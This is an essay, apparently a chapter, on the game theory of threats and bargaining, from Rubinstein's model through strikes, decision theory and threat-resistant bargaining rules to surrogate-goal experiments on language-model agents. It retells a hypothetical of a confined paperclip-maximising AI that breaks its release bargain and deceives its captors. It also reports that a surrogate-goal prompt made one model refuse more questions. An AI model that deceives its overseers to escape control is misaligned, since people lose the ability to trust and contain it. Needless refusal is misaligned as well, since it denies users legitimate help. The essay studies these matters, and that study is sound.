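Player 2 has power in Rubinstein's model because it can refuse offers. If it had to accept every offer, it would get nothing. Waiting is worth 0.474 to player 2, so it would rather refuse an offer of 0.4. By Schelling's definitions, announcing this beforehand is a warning. Player 2 would rather take 0.5 than wait, so announcing that it will refuse 0.5 would be a threat, which player 1 could safely ignore.

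Waiting is attractive only because player 1 also dislikes delay and will accept the next proposal, so each player profits from the other's impatience. Still, neither can push the other below what it would have with no agreement. They reach a nearly equal division by doing nothing harsher than withholding cooperation.

A player who could commit to a demand would do better. Binmore and colleagues point out that if player 1 could commit to holding out for some share, player 2 could do no better than accept the rest, so any division could be an equilibrium. Like Schelling, they doubt that bargainers can often make such commitments.

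### Outside options

Suppose player 2 can leave after refusing an offer and get a payoff elsewhere. According to the outside option principle, developed in the 1980s by Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky and by Shaked and Sutton, this option changes the agreement only if leaving is better for player 2 than continuing to bargain.

With an outside option of 0.3, player 2 would lose by leaving, because refusing and making a counter-offer is worth 0.474. Player 1 knows this and still offers 0.474. With an outside option of 0.6, player 2 would leave if offered less, so player 1 has to offer 0.6, but no more, because player 2 can't do better by refusing.

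The older approach treated the outside option as the disagreement point in Nash's solution and split the remaining surplus equally. The two approaches give player 2 very different shares.

| Player 2's outside option | Outside option principle (δ = 0.9) | Splitting the surplus over the outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.474 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

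The older approach is right when talks might break down by accident. Suppose the players don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good, leaving player 2 with 0.3 and player 1 with nothing. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that as the risk shrinks, the agreement approaches Nash's solution with these payoffs as the disagreement point, in which player 2 gets 0.65. A fallback of 0.3 therefore helps player 2 if an accident might impose it, but not if player 2 would have to choose it.

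In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions against each other and found that the outside option principle performed well compared with the older approach. This suggests people don't concede much to someone whose threat to leave is empty. But the subjects may not have been reasoning about credibility. Someone who favours equal shares, and gives more only to a partner who would otherwise leave, would make almost the same agreements.

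The principle also depends on when a player can leave. In the model above, player 2 always hears an offer from player 1 before leaving, so player 1 has a last chance to persuade player 2 to stay. Shaked studied markets where people make deals quickly by telephone. In these markets, a player can hang up as soon as the other refuses its offer, so it can present the offer as final. That threat is credible in only some equilibria of the game.

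### Groups that threaten to leave together

With three or more players, some of them may be able to leave as a group. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) ask how this should affect an agreement among all the players. They adapt Nash's 1950 conditions and add one about how the choice between two agreements may change when payoffs grow. Together, these conditions imply that the players should maximise the product of their gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, but only among agreements that no group would abandon. A group abandons an agreement if leaving would make every member better off.

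Threats by groups therefore work like outside options. Suppose three players share 12 and each gets nothing alone. The table shows what happens if players 1 and 2 can also leave together.

| What players 1 and 2 could share if they left | Ray and Vohra's solution | If the players first credited 1 and 2 with half of it each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 2 |
| 9 | 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 5.5, 5.5, 1 |

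Players 1 and 2 gain nothing from being able to get 6 together, because they already get 8 between them. If they could get 9 together, they would receive exactly 9.

Ray and Vohra also require a group's threat to be one that the group could agree on. Suppose three players are dividing 12, and any two of them could leave and share 10. Without this requirement, no division would be stable, because some pair would always be getting less than 10 in total. But a pair that left would have to bargain over the 10, and two players in symmetrical positions would take 5 each. A pair therefore leaves only if both members are getting less than 5, so a division of 5, 5 and 2 is stable. Player 3 could promise player 1 a share of 5.5 to leave, but player 1 could expect only 5 once they had left.

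*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends the theory to cases where a group's prospects depend on what everyone else does. If two of four firms leave a cartel, for instance, their profits depend on whether the other two stay together. Here, threats to break away can rule out every efficient arrangement.

### Strikes between fully informed sides

A union can decline a new contract and keep working at the old wage. If it strikes, it stops that work and gives up the wage. When the strike is over in a day, the union has lost money and gained nothing, so the threat to strike looks empty, though repetition can make it credible.

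*Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989) models a union and a firm that take turns proposing a wage. After each refusal, the union either works that round at the old wage or strikes, which leaves both sides with nothing for the round. Suppose the firm earns 1 per round before wages, the old wage is 0.4, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

In one equilibrium, the union never strikes, so the firm has no reason to pay more than 0.4. In another, which Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) describe in *Why Are There Strikes?*, the union strikes whenever the firm refuses its proposal but keeps working when it refuses the firm's. Let *W* be the wage the union proposes and *w* the wage the firm proposes. Each side offers the other just enough to make it accept:

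- **The firm accepts *W* if** 1 − *W* = δ(1 − *w*), since refusing means a strike now and a wage of *w* afterwards.
- **The union accepts *w* if** *w* = 0.4(1 − δ) + δ*W*, since refusing means one more round at the old wage and then *W*.

The solution is a *W* of about 0.72 and a *w* of about 0.68. The union is willing to strike because, if it didn't, both sides would switch to the equilibrium in which it never strikes, and it would get 0.4 per round. If it strikes, it loses one round's pay and then gets 0.68, which is worth about 0.62 per round.

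A more aggressive union that struck after every refusal would do worse. Both sides would get nothing until they agreed, as in Rubinstein's model, and the union could get only 0.526 when it proposed. As in Nash's theory of threats, the threatener's own losses weaken its position.

The union may also have to carry out its threat. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which a strike lasts three rounds and ends with a wage of 0.55. Both sides would prefer to agree on 0.55 immediately. But if the union tries to settle early, both sides switch to the equilibrium with a wage of 0.4, and if the firm tries, they switch to the one with a wage of about 0.7. So each waits, and together they lose about 27 percent of what they could have shared. Fernandez and Glazer suggest that tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars might happen for similar reasons.

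Chun and colleagues find the strategies in this model hard to justify in the real world and point out that it has so many equilibria that prediction is nearly impossible. The model is better evidence that informed, rational sides could strike than that actual strikes happen for this reason.

### How far repetition makes harm credible

Repetition doesn't make every threat credible. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, study players who bargain as in Rubinstein's model but also play another game in each round that ends without agreement. In their first example, that game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 0.6 and leaves the cooperator with −0.2.

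If the players always defect while they disagree, they reach Rubinstein's division. But in another equilibrium, player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects whenever player 2 has refused an offer. This makes disagreement much better for player 2, so with a δ of 0.9, player 1's share when it proposes falls from 0.526 to 0.316. Player 1 accepts a loss of 0.2 in the disagreement round because player 2 will make up for it in the next offer. Player 2 still comes out ahead because it gains 0.6 from the disagreement.

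In the second example, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 0.9, and the cooperator gets −1.1. Player 2 would now have to give up more in compensation than it gained, so both players defect in every round of disagreement, and Rubinstein's division is the only equilibrium outcome. In an ordinary repeated game, patient players could instead arrange rewards or punishments far in the future. Here, accepting an offer ends the game, so nobody can punish a player for accepting one.

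Abreu and Pearce use repetition to strengthen the justification for Nash's theory of threats. In Nash's original game, almost any division might follow once the players have chosen their threats, so the theory needs some way to choose among many equilibria. Abreu and Pearce develop a suggestion that Nash made about this problem but didn't pursue, then apply similar reasoning to repeated games in which players can sign contracts. Threats are easier to enforce in these games because a player who carries one out may still gain from a later contract.

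### When strikes are worth having

Most economic theories of strikes assume that one side lacks information. A union that doesn't know how profitable a firm is might demand a high wage and strike if the firm refuses, because a profitable firm loses more from a stoppage and is more likely to give in. A firm that can't afford the wage then has to endure the strike to prove it.

Unions can also choose a milder threat. In *Strikes and Holdouts*, Cramton and Tracy model a union that can either strike or hold out, which means working under the expired contract while negotiations continue. In the model, unions strike only when the real wage is low. Otherwise, the higher cost of a strike outweighs the extra gain they could expect from it.

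Reputation is another possible motive. Chun and colleagues discuss a model by Calabuig and Olcina in which a few unions and firms are stubborn by nature, and ordinary ones imitate them at the start of a relationship to get better terms later. They find it unsatisfying that a reputation in this model lasts forever once established. They prefer the economist John Hicks's view that unions strike occasionally to keep their threats believable, because "weapons grow rusty if unused".

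Chun and colleagues also show how patience can lead to strikes. In their model, a union and a firm spend a total of *E* in every round preparing for a possible strike, even if they settle peacefully. The union wins a strike with probability λ, and if it loses, it dissolves and neither side has to prepare again. A strike costs the two sides *K* in total. They can't both prefer peace if

*K* < *E* × δ(1 − λ)/(1 − δ).

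With an *E* of 0.1 and a λ of 1/2, this happens when *K* is below 0.05 if δ is 0.5, and when *K* is below 0.45 if δ is 0.9. More patient sides fight in more cases because they care more about ending the preparations. Patience instead made cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a single round of conflict couldn't remove one of the players.

### When both sides commit

Schelling saw bargaining partly as a struggle to be the first to commit. If both sides commit, they may be unable to agree. In 1982, Vincent Crawford modelled players who try to commit to demands without knowing whether they will later be able to back down.

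A simplified version shows why they take the risk. Suppose each player's attempt to commit to taking the whole pie succeeds with probability ρ. If only one player succeeds, that player gets everything. If both succeed, they get nothing, and if neither does, they split the pie equally.

If player 2 tries to commit only to an equal share, player 1 can expect ρ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)/2 by trying to take everything, where ρ is the probability that an attempted commitment succeeds. This is more than 1/2 whenever ρ is below 1/2. When ρ is 0.4, for example, it is 0.54. But if both players try to take everything at that ρ, each expects only 0.42, because 16 percent of the time both commitments succeed and neither player gets anything. Moderate commitments are stable only if ρ is at least 1/2, because only then is a greedy player likely enough to meet a firm opponent.

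Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report Crawford's finding that a larger penalty for backing down from a commitment does not necessarily make an impasse less likely.

Players can also lose time by pretending to be committed. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, describes a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which each player has a small chance of being too stubborn ever to back down. Ordinary players imitate the stubborn ones and choose at random when to give in, so they may agree only after a delay.

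In Rasmusen's own model, players 1 and 2 choose how tough to be, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Player 1's share is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), but talks break down with probability (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/12. In equilibrium, both choose 3, so they split the pie equally if they agree, but talks break down half the time. Each therefore expects 0.25 of the pie, although each would expect almost 0.5 if both were only slightly tough. The division is equal because a player with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so less reason to be tough. The high breakdown rate depends on the numbers chosen, and Rasmusen gives variants in which it is close to zero.

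When all players must agree, commitments make delay harder to avoid as the number of players grows. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) model bargaining among three or more players. In every round, each player can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives them less than an amount they choose. If agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium with inefficient delay. Equilibria without delay exist only if commitments are likely enough to hold and there are few enough players.

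If the rules allow even one player to be left out, the delay disappears from every equilibrium of the type Miettinen and Vanberg study, in which players' strategies don't depend on past rounds. A proposer can exclude someone who demands too much, so players compete to be included. Much like the covenant-breaker in Hobbes's reply to the Foole, a player who demands too much loses because others can manage without them. But under majority rule, a majority can also agree on something that harms the rest, a drawback that Miettinen and Vanberg deliberately leave out of their model.

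Threats can also fail when players can't see each other's demands clearly. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives examples such as a country building on disputed islands while a rival tries to work out whether the buildings are military. In the paper's model, a claimant takes some share of a resource, and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of the claim decides whether to fight. The responder has to fight after some alarming signals, because otherwise the claimant would take more. In any equilibrium where the responder sometimes gives way, the claimant takes exactly the whole resource, and the responder still sometimes fights, even though both players know each other's preferences.

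If the situation repeats and both sides see the same fairly precise signals, the responder can deter large claims by setting a threshold and fighting whenever a signal exceeds it. Enforcing the threshold is worthwhile for the responder, even at the risk of fighting over a harmless claim, because permanent conflict may follow if the responder ever fails to fight after such a signal. If only the responder sees the signals, deterrence fails for a large class of strategies.

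### The trucking game

In 1960, Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss ran the best-known experiment on the losses that threats cause. Two players ran imaginary trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Each earned 60 cents per trip, minus one cent for every second it took. The shortest route for both included a stretch of one-lane road, which they entered from opposite ends. If they met there, one had to back up. Each could take a longer route instead, but would lose money on the trip. The players did best by taking turns on the short route.

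In some pairs, one or both players controlled a gate that could block the other's truck on the one-lane road. The table shows average earnings over 20 trips.

| | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No gates** | $1.22 | $0.81 | $2.03 |
| **Only Acme has a gate** | −$1.19 | −$2.87 | −$4.06 |
| **Both have gates** | −$4.07 | −$4.69 | −$8.75 |

When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt but worse than when neither player had one. Bolt lost more when both had gates than when only Acme did. In Nash's theory, being able to do harm never hurts a player, because the players always reach an efficient agreement. In this game, the players spent much of their time blocking each other.

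The experiment doesn't show that announcing a threat is harmful, because the gates let players hurt each other without warning as well as threaten each other. They also played for imaginary money, and may have cared more about beating their partner than about their earnings. In 1966, Philip Gallo found that people who played a version of the game for real money cooperated much more than those who played for imaginary money.

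## Refusing threats and designing bargains that resist them

A coercive threat is worth making only if it has some chance of working. Some decision theorists conclude that a rational agent should refuse to give in to such threats, even when giving in would hurt it less, because threateners would leave alone an agent that refuses. Others have proposed bargaining rules that give threats less influence, or ways to reduce the harm from threats that are carried out.

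### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish a secret unless the victim pays 1. Publication would leave the victim worse off by 10 and the blackmailer worse off by 1. Once the demand has arrived, the victim gets −1 by paying and −10 by refusing, so paying looks obviously better.

But the blackmailer decides whether to make the demand by predicting the victim's answer. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability *a* and makes the demand only if he expects payment. A victim whose policy is to pay then receives the demand with probability *a* and has an expected payoff of −*a*. A victim whose policy is to refuse receives it only when the blackmailer predicts wrongly, and has an expected payoff of −10(1 − *a*). Refusing is better if *a* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

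Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares built this reasoning into functional decision theory. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an agent that follows the theory considers what would happen if the theory recommended paying, rather than what would happen if it paid. The blackmailer would then probably have predicted payment and made the demand, so the agent refuses, even after receiving the demand. An "updateless" agent also refuses, because it follows whichever policy looked best before it learned anything about its situation. A causal decision theorist pays, because refusing now can't undo the demand.

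People who don't have a policy of refusing threats can still get the benefits of one by damaging their own judgement. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines an armed robber who threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats and torture no longer influence him, and the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

The policy covers threats but not warnings. When a borrower stops paying, a bank repossesses the house to get its money back. It would do this even if it influenced nobody's behavior, so a borrower who ignored its warning letters on principle would lose the house.

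Refusing to give in also makes no sense when a threat enforces an agreement that the agent wants. If owners knew that the builder in an earlier example ignored fees for late work, they would hire someone else. An agent benefits from refusing when it would be better off if nobody could threaten it, but not when being open to punishment gets it a better bargain.

### Refusal without generosity

Soares argues that an agent that ignores threats and cooperates with its copies does both only when they serve its own goals, so it isn't friendly. Like PrudentBot, it defects against an opponent that would cooperate no matter what it did.

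In Soares's example, people have locked up a machine that wants only paperclips, and they consider releasing it in exchange for half the universe. They can't fully understand its code, so they guess that it is 50 percent likely to keep the bargain, and they release it because a quarter of the universe on average seems good enough. But they would have made the same guess about a machine that was planning to cheat. Since their decision doesn't depend on what this machine will do, it gets twice as many paperclips by keeping the whole universe.

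The machine would keep the bargain only if its captors could tell in advance whether it would keep it. They also couldn't get a share by threatening to punish it later, because it refuses threats.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent that refuses every offer it considers unfair loses a lot when the other side sincerely disagrees about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looks for a less wasteful policy. He considers a four-round prisoner's dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. Each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent insists on a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9.

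Accepting would raise the other agent's payoff from 8 to 9, but everyone who could read its code would then offer it the same deal. Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. An agent that considers 12 each fair can therefore accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, but not 11 for itself and 13 for the other. The two agents lose some of the possible gains but still do better than 8 each, and nobody profits by pretending to have a different idea of fairness.

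Yudkowsky later got the same effect by having the agent refuse unfair proposals at random. In an ultimatum game over 10 units, where a fair share is 5, a proposer might try to keep *k* units, with *k* more than 5. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*k*, so the proposer gets slightly less than 5 units on average from any unfair proposal.

| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer expects (just under) | Responder expects (just under) |
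|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 2 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

A responder who refused all of these offers would get nothing. The small extra reduction in the chance of acceptance should be larger for more unfair offers, so that greedier proposers do slightly worse.

The same rule works in a game of chicken. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other can swerve with 97 percent probability. The committed driver then expects (0.97 × 5) − (0.03 × 100) = 1.85, which is less than the fair 2.

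The driver who follows this rule expects −3.97, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving. An agent can therefore make a threat unprofitable while still giving in most of the time, but only if it knows roughly what the threatener would gain. If winning were worth 10 to the committed driver, he would expect 6.7 against an opponent who still swerved 97 percent of the time, more than the 4.5 he would expect from a coin toss. An agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs has to refuse outright, and then suffers the full harm whenever someone threatens it anyway.

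These refusals are themselves conditional harms. A responder who rejects an offer of 4 gives up 4 to deny the proposer 6. A policy of doing so is a coercive threat, like any policy of rejecting low offers in the ultimatum game. A proposer who refused to give in to threats could also see it as a threat, ignore it, and keep offering 4.

Yudkowsky's rule therefore still uses threats. It allows threats that defend a fair share and resists those that demand more, so the agents first need a standard of fairness. Yudkowsky assumes in his 2013 essay that they have one. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which states the idea mathematically, likewise starts by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

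### What refusal cannot settle

Schwarz objects that a victim already facing blackmail should pay. If $1 would save you from ruin and you will never be in such a situation again, he thinks refusing would be insane, because avoiding the blackmail is no longer one of your options. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But he denies that refusers always do better over a lifetime, since that depends on their surroundings. For example, someone might give bad options to followers of functional decision theory and good ones to everyone else.

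Schwarz also thinks an agent can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. A proud victim might prefer ruining the blackmailer to submitting. In the blackmail example above, refusing becomes the better act if the victim's pride is worth more than 9, and blackmailers who know this will look for someone else. Pride, like Parfit's drug, works by changing the agent.

A more serious difficulty is that threateners can commit too, and they may do well by ignoring refusals if targets do well by ignoring threats. In the table, a rigid threatener always makes the blackmailer's demand and carries out the threat if the target refuses. A flexible threatener makes the demand only if the target would pay. A rigid target never pays, while a flexible one pays only threateners it knows to be rigid. The table lists the threatener's payoff first.

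| | Rigid target | Flexible target |
|---|---|---|
| **Rigid threatener** | −1, −10 | 1, −1 |
| **Flexible threatener** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A threatener facing a rigid target does best to be flexible and leave it alone, while a target facing a rigid threatener does best to be flexible and pay. Both situations are equilibria, but the argument for refusing threats assumes the one in which the target is rigid. If both are rigid, the threatener carries out the threat and both do worse than under any other combination of strategies.

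In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that updateless reasoning doesn't remove this problem. It helps agents avoid commitments that ignore obvious contingencies, but they still have a reason to limit how much their choices depend on each other's. He nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Some circumstances might favour the targets, such as an agreement among them never to give in, but others could favour the threateners.

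Agents may also disagree about what is fair, and DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect artificial agents to converge on similar standards. A single disagreement isn't very wasteful under Yudkowsky's rule. If one player believes it deserves 6 of the 10 units and the other believes in equal shares, they still agree about five times out of six. But if a deal has ten parts, each with a dispute of this size, and the whole deal fails when any part does, the players reach it only 16 percent of the time. They could do better by bringing their ideas of fairness closer together, but an agent that does this too readily becomes exploitable again.

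Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested that each player should decide only what the other gets. If each thinks it deserves 6 and the other deserves 4, both get 4 and they waste 2 of the 10 units. Neither can gain by exaggerating what it deserves, because its claim doesn't affect what it receives. One reader pointed out that a player could then threaten to reduce the other's share at no loss to itself.

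Finally, some dangers don't respond to incentives. You should swerve for a boulder or a charging animal, because refusing to swerve won't lead to fewer of them. But if you swerve for anything that can't reason about you, other agents have a motive to become like that, or to send someone who can't negotiate. Companies do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who can't authorize refunds. The obvious response is to treat the sender as the threatener, but that works only if the target can tell a natural obstacle from one placed deliberately.

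### Bargaining rules that limit the influence of threats

Instead of asking each agent to refuse threats, one could change the rule agents use to divide their gains. The following game shows how much the rule matters. Player 2 owns gold worth 100 to either player. Player 1 can prepare an attack that it carries out only if player 2 keeps the gold.

| | Player 2 keeps the gold | Player 2 hands it over |
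|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does nothing** | 0, 100 | 100, 0 |
| **Player 1 prepares an attack** | −10, −900 | 100, 0 |

The coco value, which assumes that both sides are bound by their threats, gives player 1 all the gold.

**Gauthier's baseline.** Gauthier's theory excludes threats because nobody may improve their bargaining position by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. Without player 1, player 2 would have the gold and no attack to fear, so player 2 keeps all 100. The players must agree on what would have happened if one of them had been absent, and care about it. Gauthier expects constrained maximisers to refuse to cooperate with anyone who bargains from a different baseline, so his rule depends on the same kind of refusal as Yudkowsky's. The rule also lets people withhold help. Someone with the only rope on a riverbank doesn't make a drowning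 man worse off by walking away, so they can demand everything he owns in return for saving him.

**Equilibrium disagreement points.** Diffractor suggests taking a disagreement point seriously only if each side's fallback is its best response to the other's. A player who chose a fallback only to frighten the other side would regret that choice if talks failed. In the example from Nash's theory, two players divide 10 units and each can harm the other at a loss to itself. Harming the other is not a best response for either player, so they would start from 0 each and take 5 each.

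Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate through a shared random signal and none gains by deviating from the action it assigns them. Computers can find these more easily than Nash equilibria. But a game may have many of them, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one or to extend the idea to larger groups.

Some of these equilibria also rest on threats. In the gold game, doing nothing is player 1's best response if player 2 keeps the gold. But if player 2 hands it over, player 1 never has to attack, so preparing to attack is also a best response. "Prepare an attack" and "hand it over" therefore form an equilibrium, like the empty-threat equilibrium in the earlier example of subgame perfection. The gold could go entirely to either player or be split in any proportion, depending on which equilibrium they use as their fallback. A reader of Diffractor's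 post added that players might change their own preferences before bargaining, so that harming the other side really would be their best response.

**Agreement in the shadow of conflict.** Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, likewise base the disagreement point on how the parties would actually fight, but they repeat the calculation for whatever remains in dispute. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. Going to court would waste seven, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. Since neither will accept less than that, they can agree to those amounts at once and argue only about the remaining seven. A dispute over the seven would again favour the stronger sibling by two to one, so they make another partial agreement, and so on until nothing is left to dispute. The stronger sibling ends up with 6.67 euros and the weaker with 3.33.

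Nash's solution would give them 5.50 and 4.50, because it splits the seven euros equally. Esteban and Sákovics's solution thus makes power more important than Nash's does. If the stronger sibling's lawyer could reduce the other's payoff in court from 1 to 0.1, and by the same proportion in every later dispute, the weaker sibling's share would fall to 0.48 euros, compared with 4.05 under Nash's solution. The theory resists threats only in the sense that the conflict stays within the sum at stake and the parties fight to win, not to frighten each other. It also assumes that they would respect their partial agreements while fighting over the rest. Esteban and Sákovics note that countries at war sometimes do this, for instance when they agree not to bomb civilian targets.

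**The ROSE value.** Diffractor later proposed a rule called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. A coin toss decides who moves first.
2. The first mover commits to an action. The second mover would respond with whatever is best for itself, so the first mover pays it just enough to choose the response with the highest combined payoff instead.
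3. The second mover then proposes the best outcome in the whole game, guarantees the first mover the payoff from step 2, and keeps the rest.
4. Each player's value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

The hot-dog vendors from the discussion of Nash's theory show that resisting threats doesn't make a rule more equal. If vendor 1 moves first, it commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 there too but only $80 at the airport, so vendor 1 pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If vendor 2 moves first, it also commits to the beach. Vendor 1 could earn $300 there too but only $240 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays it $60 to go to the airport and keeps $140. Vendor 1 then proposes that they swap places, which raises their total to $680, and keeps $540. On average, vendor 1 gets $560 and vendor 2 gets $120, compared with $440 and $240 under the coco value.

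Diffractor proved that, under the ROSE value, a player gains nothing from having a button that lowers the other's payoff by a fixed amount whatever the other does. The harm reduces what the two can achieve together and what the victim could get alone by the same amount, so the threatener can't extract any more. If the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid an option that a player doesn't care about using, that option is worth nothing to the player under the ROSE value, but $500 under the coco value. A player who would enjoy using it as much as receiving $10 gets $10 under the ROSE value.

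Conditional threats still work. In the gold game, if player 1 moves first, it commits to attacking unless player 2 hands over all the gold, and player 2's best response is to hand it over. If player 2 moves first, it commits to keeping the gold. Each is equally likely to move first, so each gets 50 on average, although player 1 would get nothing if it couldn't attack. Player 1 gains nothing extra by threatening more harm than is needed to make player 2 give way. But the threat earns player 1 just as much even if carrying it out would leave player 1 much worse off.

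| Rule | Player 1's share of the gold | Player 2's share of the gold |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 100 | 0 |
| Gauthier's baseline | 0 | 100 |
| Equilibrium disagreement point | Anything from 0 to 100 | The rest |
| ROSE value | 50 | 50 |

The ROSE value also removes some ordinary bargaining power. A baker with a finished loaf, one customer and no other use for the bread would get almost nothing for it, because he loses nothing by giving it away. An equal split of the gains would give him half of what the loaf is worth to the customer. Under the counterfactual baseline, his refusal to sell for a penny is a threat, so a rule that ignores such threats ignores much of what people usually call bargaining. The baker could protect himself by agreeing on a price before he bakes.

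### Replacing a conflict with something less harmful

If agents can't eliminate threats, they might still be able to reduce the harm done when someone carries one out. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a general way to do this, called a safe Pareto improvement. Agents agree in advance to change how they will play, so that everyone ends up at least as well off as without the agreement, however they would otherwise have played. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have, without anyone having to fight.

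The parties may then dispute which improvement to choose instead. One might accept only a lottery with odds based on military strength, while the other insists on equal chances, and they could go to war over that.

Macé and colleagues describe a guarantee that doesn't require the parties to coordinate on a particular improvement. Suppose the efficient agreements between two players range from one that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 2 to one that gives them 3 and 6, while war would give each −5. Every efficient agreement then gives player 1 at least 3 and player 2 at least 2. Macé and colleagues construct strategies that guarantee the players at least these payoffs, even if their demands are incompatible.

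Any player can modify its planned strategy in this way without expecting to do worse. This requires that the players commit independently, can verify each other's commitments, and don't expect the change to make others bargain harder. They must also know each other's payoffs, though Macé and colleagues think the result extends to cases where they don't.

The guarantee is weak if the range of efficient agreements is wide. When two players divide a pie, each player's worst efficient agreement gives it nothing, so both can still end up with nothing. The guarantee rules out only outcomes worse than surrendering completely, such as mutual destruction.

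### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement aimed specifically at threats. The researcher Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain it with a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent beforehand to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money as being just as bad as the advertising threat. Alice can then make that threat instead. She is as likely to get what she wants, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob isn't harmed.

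Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob 50, the advertisements would cost him 300, and his agent gives in 80 percent of the time. Bob expects to lose (0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 300) = 100 if Alice threatens to run the advertisements, but only 40 if she threatens to burn the money. Alice expects the same result from either threat. Unlike a policy of refusal, a surrogate goal therefore gives threateners no reason to resist it, and Bob doesn't need to judge how strong his bargaining position is.

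For the same reason, the surrogate goal doesn't protect Bob from the demand, and his agent still gives up the market 80 percent of the time. Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, and even then she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but this could leave him worse off if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal. Some threateners might also find it easier to burn money than to hurt someone, so the harmless threat could be more common than the harmful one would have been.

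In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported a test of four ways to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner pays for a listing in its directory. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending that money on pineapple pizzas. They usually sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the modified model gave in to the money-burning threat with how often the original model gave in to the ordinary one.

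The four methods were:

- **A simple prompt**, which explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Three separate steps**, in which the model first checked for a money-burning threat, then translated it into an ordinary threat, and finally answered the translated version without seeing the original.
- **Three steps with a fine-tuned translator**, in which the researchers gave a model extra training for the translation step.
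- **Fine-tuning**, in which they trained the model to respond to money-burning threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step methods were close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to any threat, such as a fire or an art project. A surrogate goal shouldn't change how an agent behaves in these scenarios.

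| Method | Responds to both threats alike? | Typical change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Poorly | More than 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poorly | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Three steps | Well | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because a model that finds no money-burning threat answers the original question as usual. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected.

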